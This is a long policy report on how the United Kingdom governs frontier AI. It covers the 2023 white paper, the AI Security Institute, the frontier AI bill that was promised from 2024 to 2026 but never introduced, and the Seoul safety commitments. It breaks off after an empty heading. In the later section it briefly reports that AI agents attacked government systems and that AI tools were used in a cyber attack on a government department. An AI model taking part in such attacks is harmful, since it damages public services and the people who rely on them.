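# Voluntary commitments and statutory regulation of frontier AI in the United Kingdom

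## Frontier AI, the 2023 policy and how British law is made

The United Kingdom has no Act of Parliament specifically for companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies publish safety promises, several let a government institute test models before release, and they answer to the same regulators as any other business. British governments have promised binding rules since 2024, but none has brought a bill to Parliament. On 6 December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The dispute is about whether promises and testing without legal backing are enough, and whether a British statute would work better.

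For its 2023 summit, the government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026, so the drafters of a law could not simply list models by name. They would need a threshold that can be updated.

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. Most are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI), and Mistral is French. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American group. A British frontier law would therefore apply mainly to foreign companies.

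### Promises, guidance and law

People in this debate use "commitment", "agreement", "guidance" and "rules" loosely. The legal differences are large.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What follows if someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise, or voluntary commitment | A company, alone or with others | No legal penalty for the breach itself. Ministers, customers and journalists can complain. |
| Memorandum of understanding | The government and a company, in writing | No penalty and no damages. Either side can walk away. |
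| Regulatory guidance | A regulator, explaining how it reads the law it enforces | Ignoring guidance is not normally an offence. The regulator can act if the conduct also breaks the underlying law. |
| Secondary legislation | A minister, using a power in an Act | The penalties that the Act allows, such as fines. A court can quash regulations that go beyond the power. |
| Act of Parliament | Both Houses of Parliament, with the monarch's assent | The penalties in the Act. A court cannot strike the Act down. |

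A promise can still have limited legal effects. A company that advertises a safety practice it does not follow may be misleading consumers, which is unlawful. But the unlawful act is then the deception rather than the broken promise, and a regulator has to prove it.

Statutory regulation does not always bind AI companies. Parliament can place a duty only on a regulator, or it can place one on developers without giving anyone the power to inspect them. The effect of any proposal therefore depends partly on who owes the duty, who can demand information, and who can impose a penalty.

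### How a policy becomes law

A party usually first proposes new laws in its election manifesto. Once in office, ministers list the bills they plan for the session in the King's Speech, which they write and the monarch reads out. Neither document obliges them to act, and a bill announced in the speech can be delayed or dropped. However, by convention, the House of Lords does not vote down a bill at second reading if it carries out a manifesto promise.

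Ministers often consult before they legislate. They publish proposals, sometimes as a white paper, invite replies for a few months and then publish a response. The bill follows. In each House it has a formal first reading, a second reading where members debate the principle, a committee stage where they examine the text line by line, a report stage for further amendments, and a third reading. The two Houses then settle their differences and the monarch gives assent. The Lords can amend and delay bills, but the Commons can eventually pass most of its own bills without the Lords' consent.

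Much of the detail usually comes after the Act, in regulations. An Act can therefore leave the hardest questions, such as which models it covers and what a test must include, for ministers to answer later. Parliament can normally approve or reject these regulations but cannot amend them.

A shorter route is to add clauses to a bill already in Parliament, which ministers can do if the new matter falls within the bill's scope. In October 2026, when the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in the Lords, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written statement to Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill's regime against AI risks to essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

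Members outside the government have less power. Some sit on select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs, peers or both. A select committee can take evidence, question ministers in public and publish recommendations, to which the government by convention replies. It cannot make ministers accept its findings or introduce a bill. In February 2026, for instance, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, took evidence on AI regulation from Narayan, according to the transcript in its *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

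An MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill. It goes through the same stages as other bills and, if it passes, becomes an ordinary Act, but few pass. In the Commons these bills get priority on only thirteen Fridays in a normal session, and opponents can talk until the time runs out. Without government support, a bill can realistically achieve a debate, a detailed text that others can reuse, and some pressure on ministers.

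### The March 2023 white paper

Current policy goes back to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. Ministers proposed to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology. A chatbot that handles customer requests for an online clothes shop poses different risks from a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis, and they thought existing regulators could best judge each in its own field. They gave those regulators five principles:

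- **Safety, security and robustness.** Systems should work reliably, and the organisations responsible should keep assessing the risks throughout a system's life.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI, and regulators should have enough information to do their work.
- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
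- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

The principles had no legal force. Regulators were to apply them using their existing powers, and ministers decided against creating an AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion and conflict with existing regulators. The financial, data protection, competition and communications regulators already coordinated some of their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, as the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* describes.

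Ministers chose not to legislate mainly because they feared that rigid requirements would hold back innovation and slow the government's response to changes in the technology. They thought legal definitions of AI would quickly become outdated, so they described it by two traits, adaptivity (it learns patterns its makers did not program) and autonomy (it can act without constant human control). They also worried about small firms that could not afford the compliance work. And they wanted more evidence first, citing a review in which Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser until 2023, had warned that rushing to regulate would stifle innovation.

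Some regulators had told ministers that they lacked a statutory basis for applying the principles. "When parliamentary time allows", ministers therefore expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. The duty would not have applied to AI companies. The government also conceded that its approach gave the public no new rights or routes to redress.

The sector-led plan was weakest on general-purpose models. In the same white paper, the UK government acknowledged that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. Despite this gap, it judged specific action "premature" and argued that placing too much responsibility on developers, whose models other businesses use in many ways, would hamper innovation. It suggested a legal requirement, to be considered later, to report models above a certain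 size, measured by the computing power used to train them.

### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

Seven months later Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. On the first day, 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint declaration (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* affirms that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing. The declaration is a political text, so no signatory can take another signatory or a company to court over it.

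A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The list includes neither China nor any Chinese developer. Governments and companies agreed that both had a role in testing the next generation of models before and after release.

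The summit also brought an early success for voluntary measures. Before it, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. This was an easy case, though, because the companies were asked only to publish and the summit was about to draw public attention to them.

Britain's own contribution was a new public body, the AI Safety Institute. It began earlier in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a Lords committee that Sunak had announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent institute. The institute launched on 2 November. Its first stated mission, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023),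 was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

The institute's jobs were to test advanced systems, do safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. Ministers made clear that it was not a regulator. It also would not certify any model as safe, because ministers doubted that existing techniques could justify doing so. If its staff found a dangerous capability, they would raise it with the developer and the rest of government.

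In February 2025 Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary in a Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He also gave it a stronger emphasis on national security and crime, and said it would not concern itself with bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained no legal powers. Narayan told Parliament that it had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026.

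### The February 2024 response

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) responded to the replies to its white paper. It kept the sector-led approach for most AI but changed the government's position on the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers now wrote that every country would eventually need legislation. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024) reported the change as the first official recognition that voluntary commitments might not be enough.

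They illustrated the problem with an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's model. The model was trained on biased employment data, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, who brings a discrimination claim. The law will commonly hold the accountancy firm liable, as the last business in the chain, though it played no part in training the model. The supplier may be liable in limited circumstances. The foreign developer, which is best placed to fix the fault, may never be held responsible.

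The ministers also doubted that companies' goodwill would last. Companies were racing to release more capable systems, commercial incentives might not match the public good, and voluntary arrangements would become harder to run if more firms reached the frontier. The ministers outlined rules that would cover a small number of developers, chosen by a combination of training compute and measured capabilities. Possible duties included disclosure about training data, risk management and corporate governance requirements. They said only that there was an emerging consensus that testing before release was worth exploring.

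But the same document set a demanding list of conditions. Before legislating, the government would need to conclude that:

- existing measures no longer dealt adequately with the risks;
- it had found targeted measures that would;
- it could not be sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
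- binding rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

Read literally, the condition on voluntary commitments is not hard to meet, since it would take only one important company breaking its word. The last condition is much harder, because ministers would need to be confident about the effects of rules that nobody in Britain had yet tried. Ministers attached no date or measurement to the conditions, so a government could accept the case for binding rules in principle and still decide every year that it was too early to introduce them. The Conservatives lost office in July 2024 without introducing a bill, and the promise passed to Labour.

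### Who is responsible for AI in December 2026

Until July 2026 most of this work sat in one place, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham abolished the department soon after becoming prime minister and divided its functions, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out:

- The Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, has AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI.
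- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), under Reynolds, took over science and innovation. AI policy and the adoption of AI across the economy are there too.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), under Lisa Nandy, has online safety, telecoms and media.

Narayan is Minister of State for AI in both the Cabinet Office and BIST. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists AISI under his Cabinet Office role and "AI policy" under his BIST role. He also attends Cabinet and leads a new AI Taskforce to carry out the government's AI strategy. The Taskforce's chair reports directly to the prime minister, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The chair is Lord (Patrick) Vallance, whose review ministers cited in 2023 as a reason not to regulate early.

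Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* reported that two weeks after the split was announced, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were still asking three secretaries of state where DSIT's staff would go. The split also means that a frontier AI bill would probably need the agreement of at least two departments, one responsible for the policy and the other for the people who test the models. In October Narayan told Parliament that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own systems, but he announced government testing, cyber defence and incident planning, with no new duty on developers. Reynolds was blunter in December, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

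## How the promised frontier AI bill was delayed and never introduced, 2024 to 2026

On 13 June 2024, three weeks before the general election, Labour promised in its manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" on the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) reported. Labour then won a Commons majority of more than 150, enough to pass a bill without any other party's votes, but thirty months later no minister had introduced one.

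Ministers said little in public about why the bill was delayed and never introduced. Much of this account comes from newspaper reports, mainly in the Guardian, that often relied on unnamed sources in the Labour Party or the government. The right-hand column of the table below shows whether each step is based on official statements or on these reports.

| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | Labour promises binding regulation of a handful of companies | Manifesto |
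| 17 July 2024 | The King's Speech mentions AI legislation but names no bill | Official text |
| 6 November 2024 | Peter Kyle promises a law within a year to make testing agreements binding | Kyle, on the record |
| January 2025 | The government agrees that AI-specific law is required and promises to consult "shortly" | Official response to MPs |
| 24 February 2025 | Ministers have put the bill off until at least the summer, to stay close to the Trump administration | Guardian, unnamed Labour sources |
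| June 2025 | Kyle plans a "comprehensive" bill that also covers copyright, at least a year later | Guardian |
| March 2026 | Ministers retreat from their copyright plan | Official |
| May 2026 | The second King's Speech contains no frontier AI bill | Official text |
| July 2026 | Andy Burnham replaces Keir Starmer and abolishes DSIT | Official |
| 18 September 2026 | Work under Starmer on compulsory pre-release testing has lapsed | Guardian |
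| 23 September 2026 | The AI minister keeps "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" | Letter to a select committee |
| 6 December 2026 | Jonathan Reynolds rejects a law requiring independent testing | Reynolds, on the BBC |

### A pledge without a bill, June and July 2024

The manifesto pledge made clear which companies a law would cover, but it gave no date, named no regulator and did not describe what those companies would have to do.

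Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, added some detail at London Tech Week the same month. According to *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*, by the law firm Harbottle & Lewis, he said Labour would require frontier labs "to release their safety data" and would write the voluntary code's existing standards into law. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, similarly wrote in its briefing *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* that Labour would leave the existing codes unchanged but make sure companies followed them.

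This proposal was modest because a company that has to release its safety data still decides which tests to run and how thoroughly to run them. If it has to hand over the model, someone else can make those choices. Kyle moved from the first idea to the second within five months, and the manifesto wording was broad enough to cover both.

In its first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developing the most powerful AI models. The official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the names of bills in square brackets after the promises they are meant to carry out, but there is no bill name after the sentence on AI. The sentence just before it says that the government "will legislate" on employment rights, and is followed by the Employment Rights Bill in brackets.

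Lawyers who followed the subject had expected more on AI in the speech. Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech* (2024) described the AI measures as "unexpectedly omitted" from an otherwise packed programme. Osborne Clarke found just two mentions of AI in the accompanying briefing notes. It suggested that either the legislation needed more work, or ministers wanted to consult again because they disagreed, or lacked direction, on the harder questions. The firm also noted that DSIT had already been working on a draft.

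Harbottle & Lewis suggested at the time that, without an AI bill, ministers could still take a power to make secondary legislation on AI codes and standards, possibly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the legislative programme. More than two years later, ministers turned to that bill for a narrower purpose.

### The short bill, November 2024 to spring 2025

Kyle, now technology secretary, gave the firmest version of the promise on 6 November 2024, the day after Donald Trump won the American presidential election. He told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary agreements on testing were working, but that the government would legislate within the next year to make them legally binding. He also said he would turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, which would give it some independence from ministers.

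The bill he had in mind was short. The Guardian later reported that it would have required companies to hand over large models for the institute to test. It did not cover copyright, which the government was handling separately.

In January 2025 the government replied in writing to a report on AI governance that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had published before the election. Ministers agreed that AI-specific legislation was required and said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, as SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) recorded. Because this was a formal reply to Parliament, it is better evidence of government policy than a remark at a conference.

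That same month Starmer launched a plan to spread AI through the economy. He said that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". This is a sensible reason to delay rules on how to build or use AI, but a poor reason to delay Kyle's bill, which was meant to guarantee that the government could test the models.

On 24 February the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. Three Labour sources said that ministers had meant to publish it before Christmas and that it would now not appear before the summer. One said that there were still no hard proposals. But another said that officials had prepared a version months earlier, and that it was now in doubt because of Trump and because ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

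A spokesperson, however, said the government remained committed to legislation, was still refining its proposals and would consult "in due course". About six weeks earlier, the government had said "shortly". When MPs asked Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, about the legislation, he told them that there was no bill.

Other events that month fit the sources' account. At a summit in Paris on 11 February, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked heavy regulation of AI, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the final declaration. Three days later, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it a stronger focus on security. However, the British government said it had refused to sign because the declaration was too vague on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A government that still wanted a law at home could have made the same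 complaint.

### The "comprehensive" bill and copyright, June 2025 to March 2026

In early June 2025 the Guardian reported a second, longer postponement. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" AI bill, covering both safety and copyright, in the next session of Parliament. The next King's Speech was not due until spring 2026, so the bill would be delayed by at least a year. The promised consultation on frontier AI had still not appeared.

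The copyright dispute was about developers training their models on text, images and music, much of it under copyright. In December 2024 the government had proposed a copyright exception that would let developers copy any work they could lawfully access, unless the owner had opted out. AI companies wanted an exception like this. Musicians, writers, publishers and film-makers were furious because they would have had to police the use of their own work, and many doubted that a workable way to opt out existed.

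The dispute over copyright then moved to Parliament, during debate on an unrelated measure, the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Peers led by the film director Beeban Kidron repeatedly added clauses that would have made AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used, and the Commons removed them each time. The bill passed in June 2025 without the clauses, but ministers had to accept a duty to publish a report on copyright and AI, with an economic impact assessment, within nine months.

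A combined bill had some attractions for Kyle. Peers had just shown that they would use any available bill to press the copyright question, and a short AI safety bill would have been the obvious next target. They could have done this only if the bill's scope allowed copyright amendments, and ministers have a good deal of control over scope when they draft a bill. A combined bill would also have let the government tell the creative industries that a proper answer was coming.

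Frontier safety legislation now had to wait for the government to resolve copyright, a much harder question. Kyle's short bill would have affected perhaps a dozen companies, several of which already let the institute test their models. Copyright set two large industries against each other, and no compromise was in sight. The nine-month deadline also meant ministers would not publish their conclusions on copyright until March 2026.

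In September 2025, before the bill was introduced, Starmer moved Kyle to the business department and made Liz Kendall technology secretary. Kanishka Narayan became AI minister in the same reshuffle. In October, Kendall announced plans for an AI Growth Lab, in which companies could try out AI products under supervision while regulators temporarily relaxed some of their rules. The lab is meant to help businesses adopt AI when existing rules get in the way, which is the opposite of the problem in the manifesto. It would not give anyone access to a frontier model.

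By the end of the year some people in the party were getting impatient. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece from inside Labour, quoted the manifesto pledge and complained that there was still no bill "more than a year later". It blamed "competing priorities". The phrase is mild and names nobody, as one would expect from a supporter, but a supporter also has no reason to make the government look bad.

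The government's consultation on copyright had meanwhile drawn more than 11,000 responses. Only 3% of those who answered through the online questionnaire supported the opt-out exception that ministers preferred. These respondents were not a representative sample of the public, and creative organisations had campaigned hard for replies, but the result still made it difficult for ministers to claim that the plan had support.

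In March 2026 ministers gave up the opt-out as their preferred option without settling on a replacement. This left the "comprehensive" bill without its copyright half. Ministers could then have gone back to the short bill of 2024, which had never depended on copyright. They had about two months before the next King's Speech.

### The May 2026 King's Speech

The second King's Speech contained no frontier AI bill. The first session of this Parliament had lasted almost two years, roughly twice the normal length, so a lack of parliamentary time explains little of the delay up to that point.

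The government offered only the legislation and plans on AI that it already had. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, continued into the new session. It was written to protect essential services from cyber attacks and did not require AI companies to let anyone test their models. The AI Growth Lab focused on AI adoption, and testing of frontier models remained voluntary.

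The omission did not rule out a bill later in the session, because governments sometimes introduce bills that the King's Speech has not mentioned. But it removed the usual deadline. In 2024 ministers had at least told Parliament that they were looking for suitable legislation, and MPs could ask about their progress.

### The lapsed testing plan and the end of DSIT

On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that Starmer's government had worked on making pre-release testing compulsory during his last months as prime minister, and that this work had lapsed. It is hard to know how serious the plan was, because the government had published no draft bill or consultation on it, and officials work on many options that a Cabinet never approves. But the report suggests that the government was still considering the central idea of Kyle's short bill in 2026, after the public promise had largely disappeared.

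Burnham took office in July with other priorities. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, listed them as the cost of living, the transfer of power to the regions and the funding of social care. Starmer had talked constantly about growth and AI as a source of it. In his first week, Burnham also scrapped the government's digital identity scheme, announcing the decision from Downing Street. The new government made no such announcement about compulsory testing, so it did not have to defend a decision to drop it.

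The abolition of DSIT brought immediate criticism. *'Phenomenal waste of time'* (Koopman, 2026) reported questions about the decision on 21 July, the day of the announcement. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that ministers faced an urgent question in the Lords the next day about what would happen to funding and strategy for AI and science. In *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*, Wilson (2026) criticised Burnham for spreading AI across four departments and predicted that he would regret it.

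Ball found that experts were divided over whether the change was a mistake. There is a reasonable case that the Cabinet Office, which now has the AI Security Institute, is better placed to handle a subject that affects every department. A small technology department had failed to produce the bill in two years, and Narayan gained the right to attend Cabinet.

In the short run, though, the reorganisation hindered the bill. On 11 September, more than seven weeks after the announcement, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had not yet been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). A bill needs a team of officials and lawyers who know what ministers want, and a minister who will push for a place in the legislative programme. Both would have been difficult to get that summer.

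### From "nothing is off the table" to a refusal

Events outside the government's control brought the subject back in September. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reports emerged that AI agents from American companies had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. This was the event most directly relevant to the missing bill, since Kyle's version would not have let the company decline.

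Ministers at first responded that "nothing is off the table". On 16 September Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask about the government's approach. In his reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and enclosed an article he had published in the Times. He wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

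Narayan replied five days after the Guardian's report about compulsory testing. He neither confirmed nor denied that such work had existed, and he did not use the word "legislation". "The full range" presumably includes a law, but a minister can consider a law for years without introducing it.

Within a week his emphasis had changed. At the end of September he was calling on countries to strengthen and build defences against AI risks, as reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026). Such defences reduce the damage a dangerous model can do, but they put no obligation on the company that made it.

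Then, at the Labour Party conference, Narayan argued that a law was unnecessary. He said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could outmanoeuvre human control, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, Narayan's reasons were that Britain does not have the energy supply or the data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country.

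Neither reason is convincing. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a lawsuit by the owners. A developer with licences, or with its own material, can train any model it likes. The supposed lack of computing power is also an odd reason for this government to give, because it is trying to build more. Narayan himself said he wanted more data centre capacity by the end of the decade, and DSIT had expected capacity to at least double between 2024 and 2030.

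More importantly, the argument concerns Britain, but the companies in Labour's manifesto do most of their training in America and China. Breese's account of *Getty Images v Stability AI* shows how little British copyright law can do about training abroad. Getty, a picture agency, sued over the training of an image generator, but had to drop that part of its claim because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain. A model can be built entirely abroad and be on sale in Britain the same day, and Kyle's bill was about testing such models.

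Narayan presented copyright law as a safeguard, but in December 2024 his own government had proposed relaxing it so that developers could train models in Britain more easily.

On 1 October Narayan was looking for a middle position between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). The headline suggests he thought doomerism was the bigger problem in Parliament. On 12 October he gave a speech at Imperial College London, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). In his written statement that month, he pointed to only one piece of legislation, the cyber bill.

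MPs were moving in the opposite direction. On 18 November Byrne's committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its first report from a long inquiry into AI. The committee concluded that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to access models. It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together, which would probably not have been needed if the government had introduced the bill it promised in 2024. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour MPs, so the criticism did not come only from the opposition.

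Burnham sounded more alarmed by the end of the month. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, that countries must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presented this as a call for international action. Burnham had also just confirmed that a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had probably used AI tools.

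Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, listed Burnham's four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and more benefit with less risk. Khan objected that "principles are not laws" and noted that Burnham still had not committed to any laws. Independent verification means that someone other than the company checks its safety claims, and it is difficult to see how a government could rely on that if the company is free to refuse.

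Six days later Reynolds rejected a law that would have required it, speaking on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. Business Quarter reported his argument that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. Until this autumn, the government had nearly always explained the delay as a matter of timing, saying that the proposals needed refining or that a consultation was on its way. Reynolds objected to the policy itself. He had been in the Cabinet in July 2024, when the government told Parliament that it would seek to legislate.

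### How well four explanations fit

**American pressure** is the explanation with the most direct evidence for the delay in early 2025. The Guardian's sources named Trump as the reason, and the timing fits. But it does not explain what happened in July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. His administration was requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, so a British testing law would have been in line with American policy. Kyle then repeated the promise of a bill the day after Trump's election.

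The 2025 sources described British ministers who wanted to align with Washington and feared putting off AI companies. They did not describe an American demand to drop the bill. Ministers may have been right about how the Americans would react, but on this evidence they gave way before anyone had publicly asked them to. A year later Britain also had a technology deal with the United States to consider, and Reynolds's argument in December 2026 followed the same reasoning.

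Copyright best explains the delay from June 2025 to March 2026. Once Kyle had combined copyright with AI safety, a safety bill could not go ahead until ministers decided what they wanted on training data, and they never did. Ministers had created this problem themselves, since the original bill did not cover copyright and no law required them to combine the two. Copyright is a poor explanation of why the bill did not come back, because ministers could have separated the subjects again when the copyright plan collapsed, and they still left the safety bill out of the King's Speech.

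Kyle had a real political problem in June 2025 because the Lords were in revolt over copyright. That is enough to explain the change to a "comprehensive" bill without assuming bad faith, though the February report makes it plausible that ministers had already lost interest and the new bill was a polite way to postpone legislation.

**The growth agenda** is harder to test as an explanation, because it would fit almost anything the government did. Starmer wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and one of the Guardian's sources said that ministers worried about putting them off. But Labour had promised both growth and binding rules in its manifesto, and evidently thought it could have both, so a wish for growth cannot by itself explain why the government later put growth ahead of binding rules. Burnham, who talked much less about AI as a source of growth, did not revive the bill either.

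The frontier AI bill was probably delayed because it was a low priority. It would have brought in no investment, and most voters would not have noticed its absence. When it conflicted with other goals, such as good relations with Washington or the creative industries, few people in government had a strong reason to defend it.

**Turnover** is a plausible explanation for what happened in the summer of 2026. The work on compulsory testing lapsed at about the time the prime minister changed and the department responsible for AI policy disappeared, and by September some of its staff still did not know where they belonged. But turnover explains very little about the first fourteen months, when Starmer, Kyle and DSIT were all in place and the bill slipped twice. Some ministers also stayed on in 2026. Narayan, AI minister since September 2025, was promoted, and Vallance went from science minister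 to chair of the AI Taskforce. Both had been in the government that promised the bill, so Burnham's team probably knew about it.

None of the four explanations accounts for the first omission, in July 2024, which may be the most important. The new government had just won a large majority, the administration in Washington was friendly, and there was no fight over copyright. The most likely explanation still seems to be the one Osborne Clarke suggested at the time, that the legislation was not ready. Labour had decided which companies to regulate but not what to require of them. Seven months later, a Guardian source said there were still no hard proposals, and by then the politics had become much less favourable.

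## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments and how far companies have kept them

Because no bill followed, the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments are still Britain's main written standard for frontier developers. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government had only asked companies to publish whatever safety policies they had. The commitments also set out what such a policy should contain and include a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

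Yoshua Bengio, who leads the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to follow, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked DSIT whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

### What the companies promised

The text opens with eight general practices, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting what a model can and cannot do. These closely follow promises American companies made to the White House in 2023. The new material is in eight numbered clauses on severe risks, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full.

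| Clause | What the company promises | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Whether to test during training, and which outside evaluations to consider |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to monitor how close a model is to them | Where the thresholds lie |
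| III | To explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards are good enough |
| IV | To say what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below one | Whether the remaining risk is below the threshold |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | How to organise itself, and what is sufficient |
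| VII | To be open about how it carries out the promises, and to share more detail with trusted bodies | What is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its compliance | Whether outsiders take part at all |

Clause IV, the strongest, commits a company to withhold a model, and even stop developing it, if no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold. But the company itself sets the threshold and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer that sets very high thresholds, or trusts its own safeguards too easily, can release everything it builds without breaking the commitment.

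The commitments put some limits on this freedom. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the text does not define "severe" or "intolerable". Governments at the summit separately agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, did not produce any shared thresholds.

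Under Clause VIII, companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, so a company that involves none can comply by saying so. This is one reason why Anthropic did not clearly break the Seoul commitments in September 2026, when it declined to submit its latest model to AISI.

The commitments also give Britain less than a host might expect. Companies should take input on thresholds from their "home governments" and share confidential details with them, again "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, and no signatory is headquartered in Britain. Google signed for Google DeepMind, so even the London laboratory's home government is the American one. Companies can share information with other trusted bodies, which may include AISI, but they do not have to choose AISI.

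The signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. A provision like this was unavoidable in 2024, when hardly anyone had experience writing these policies. But it allows companies to weaken their policies as well as strengthen them, and no outside body has to approve the change.

### Who signed, and who then published a framework

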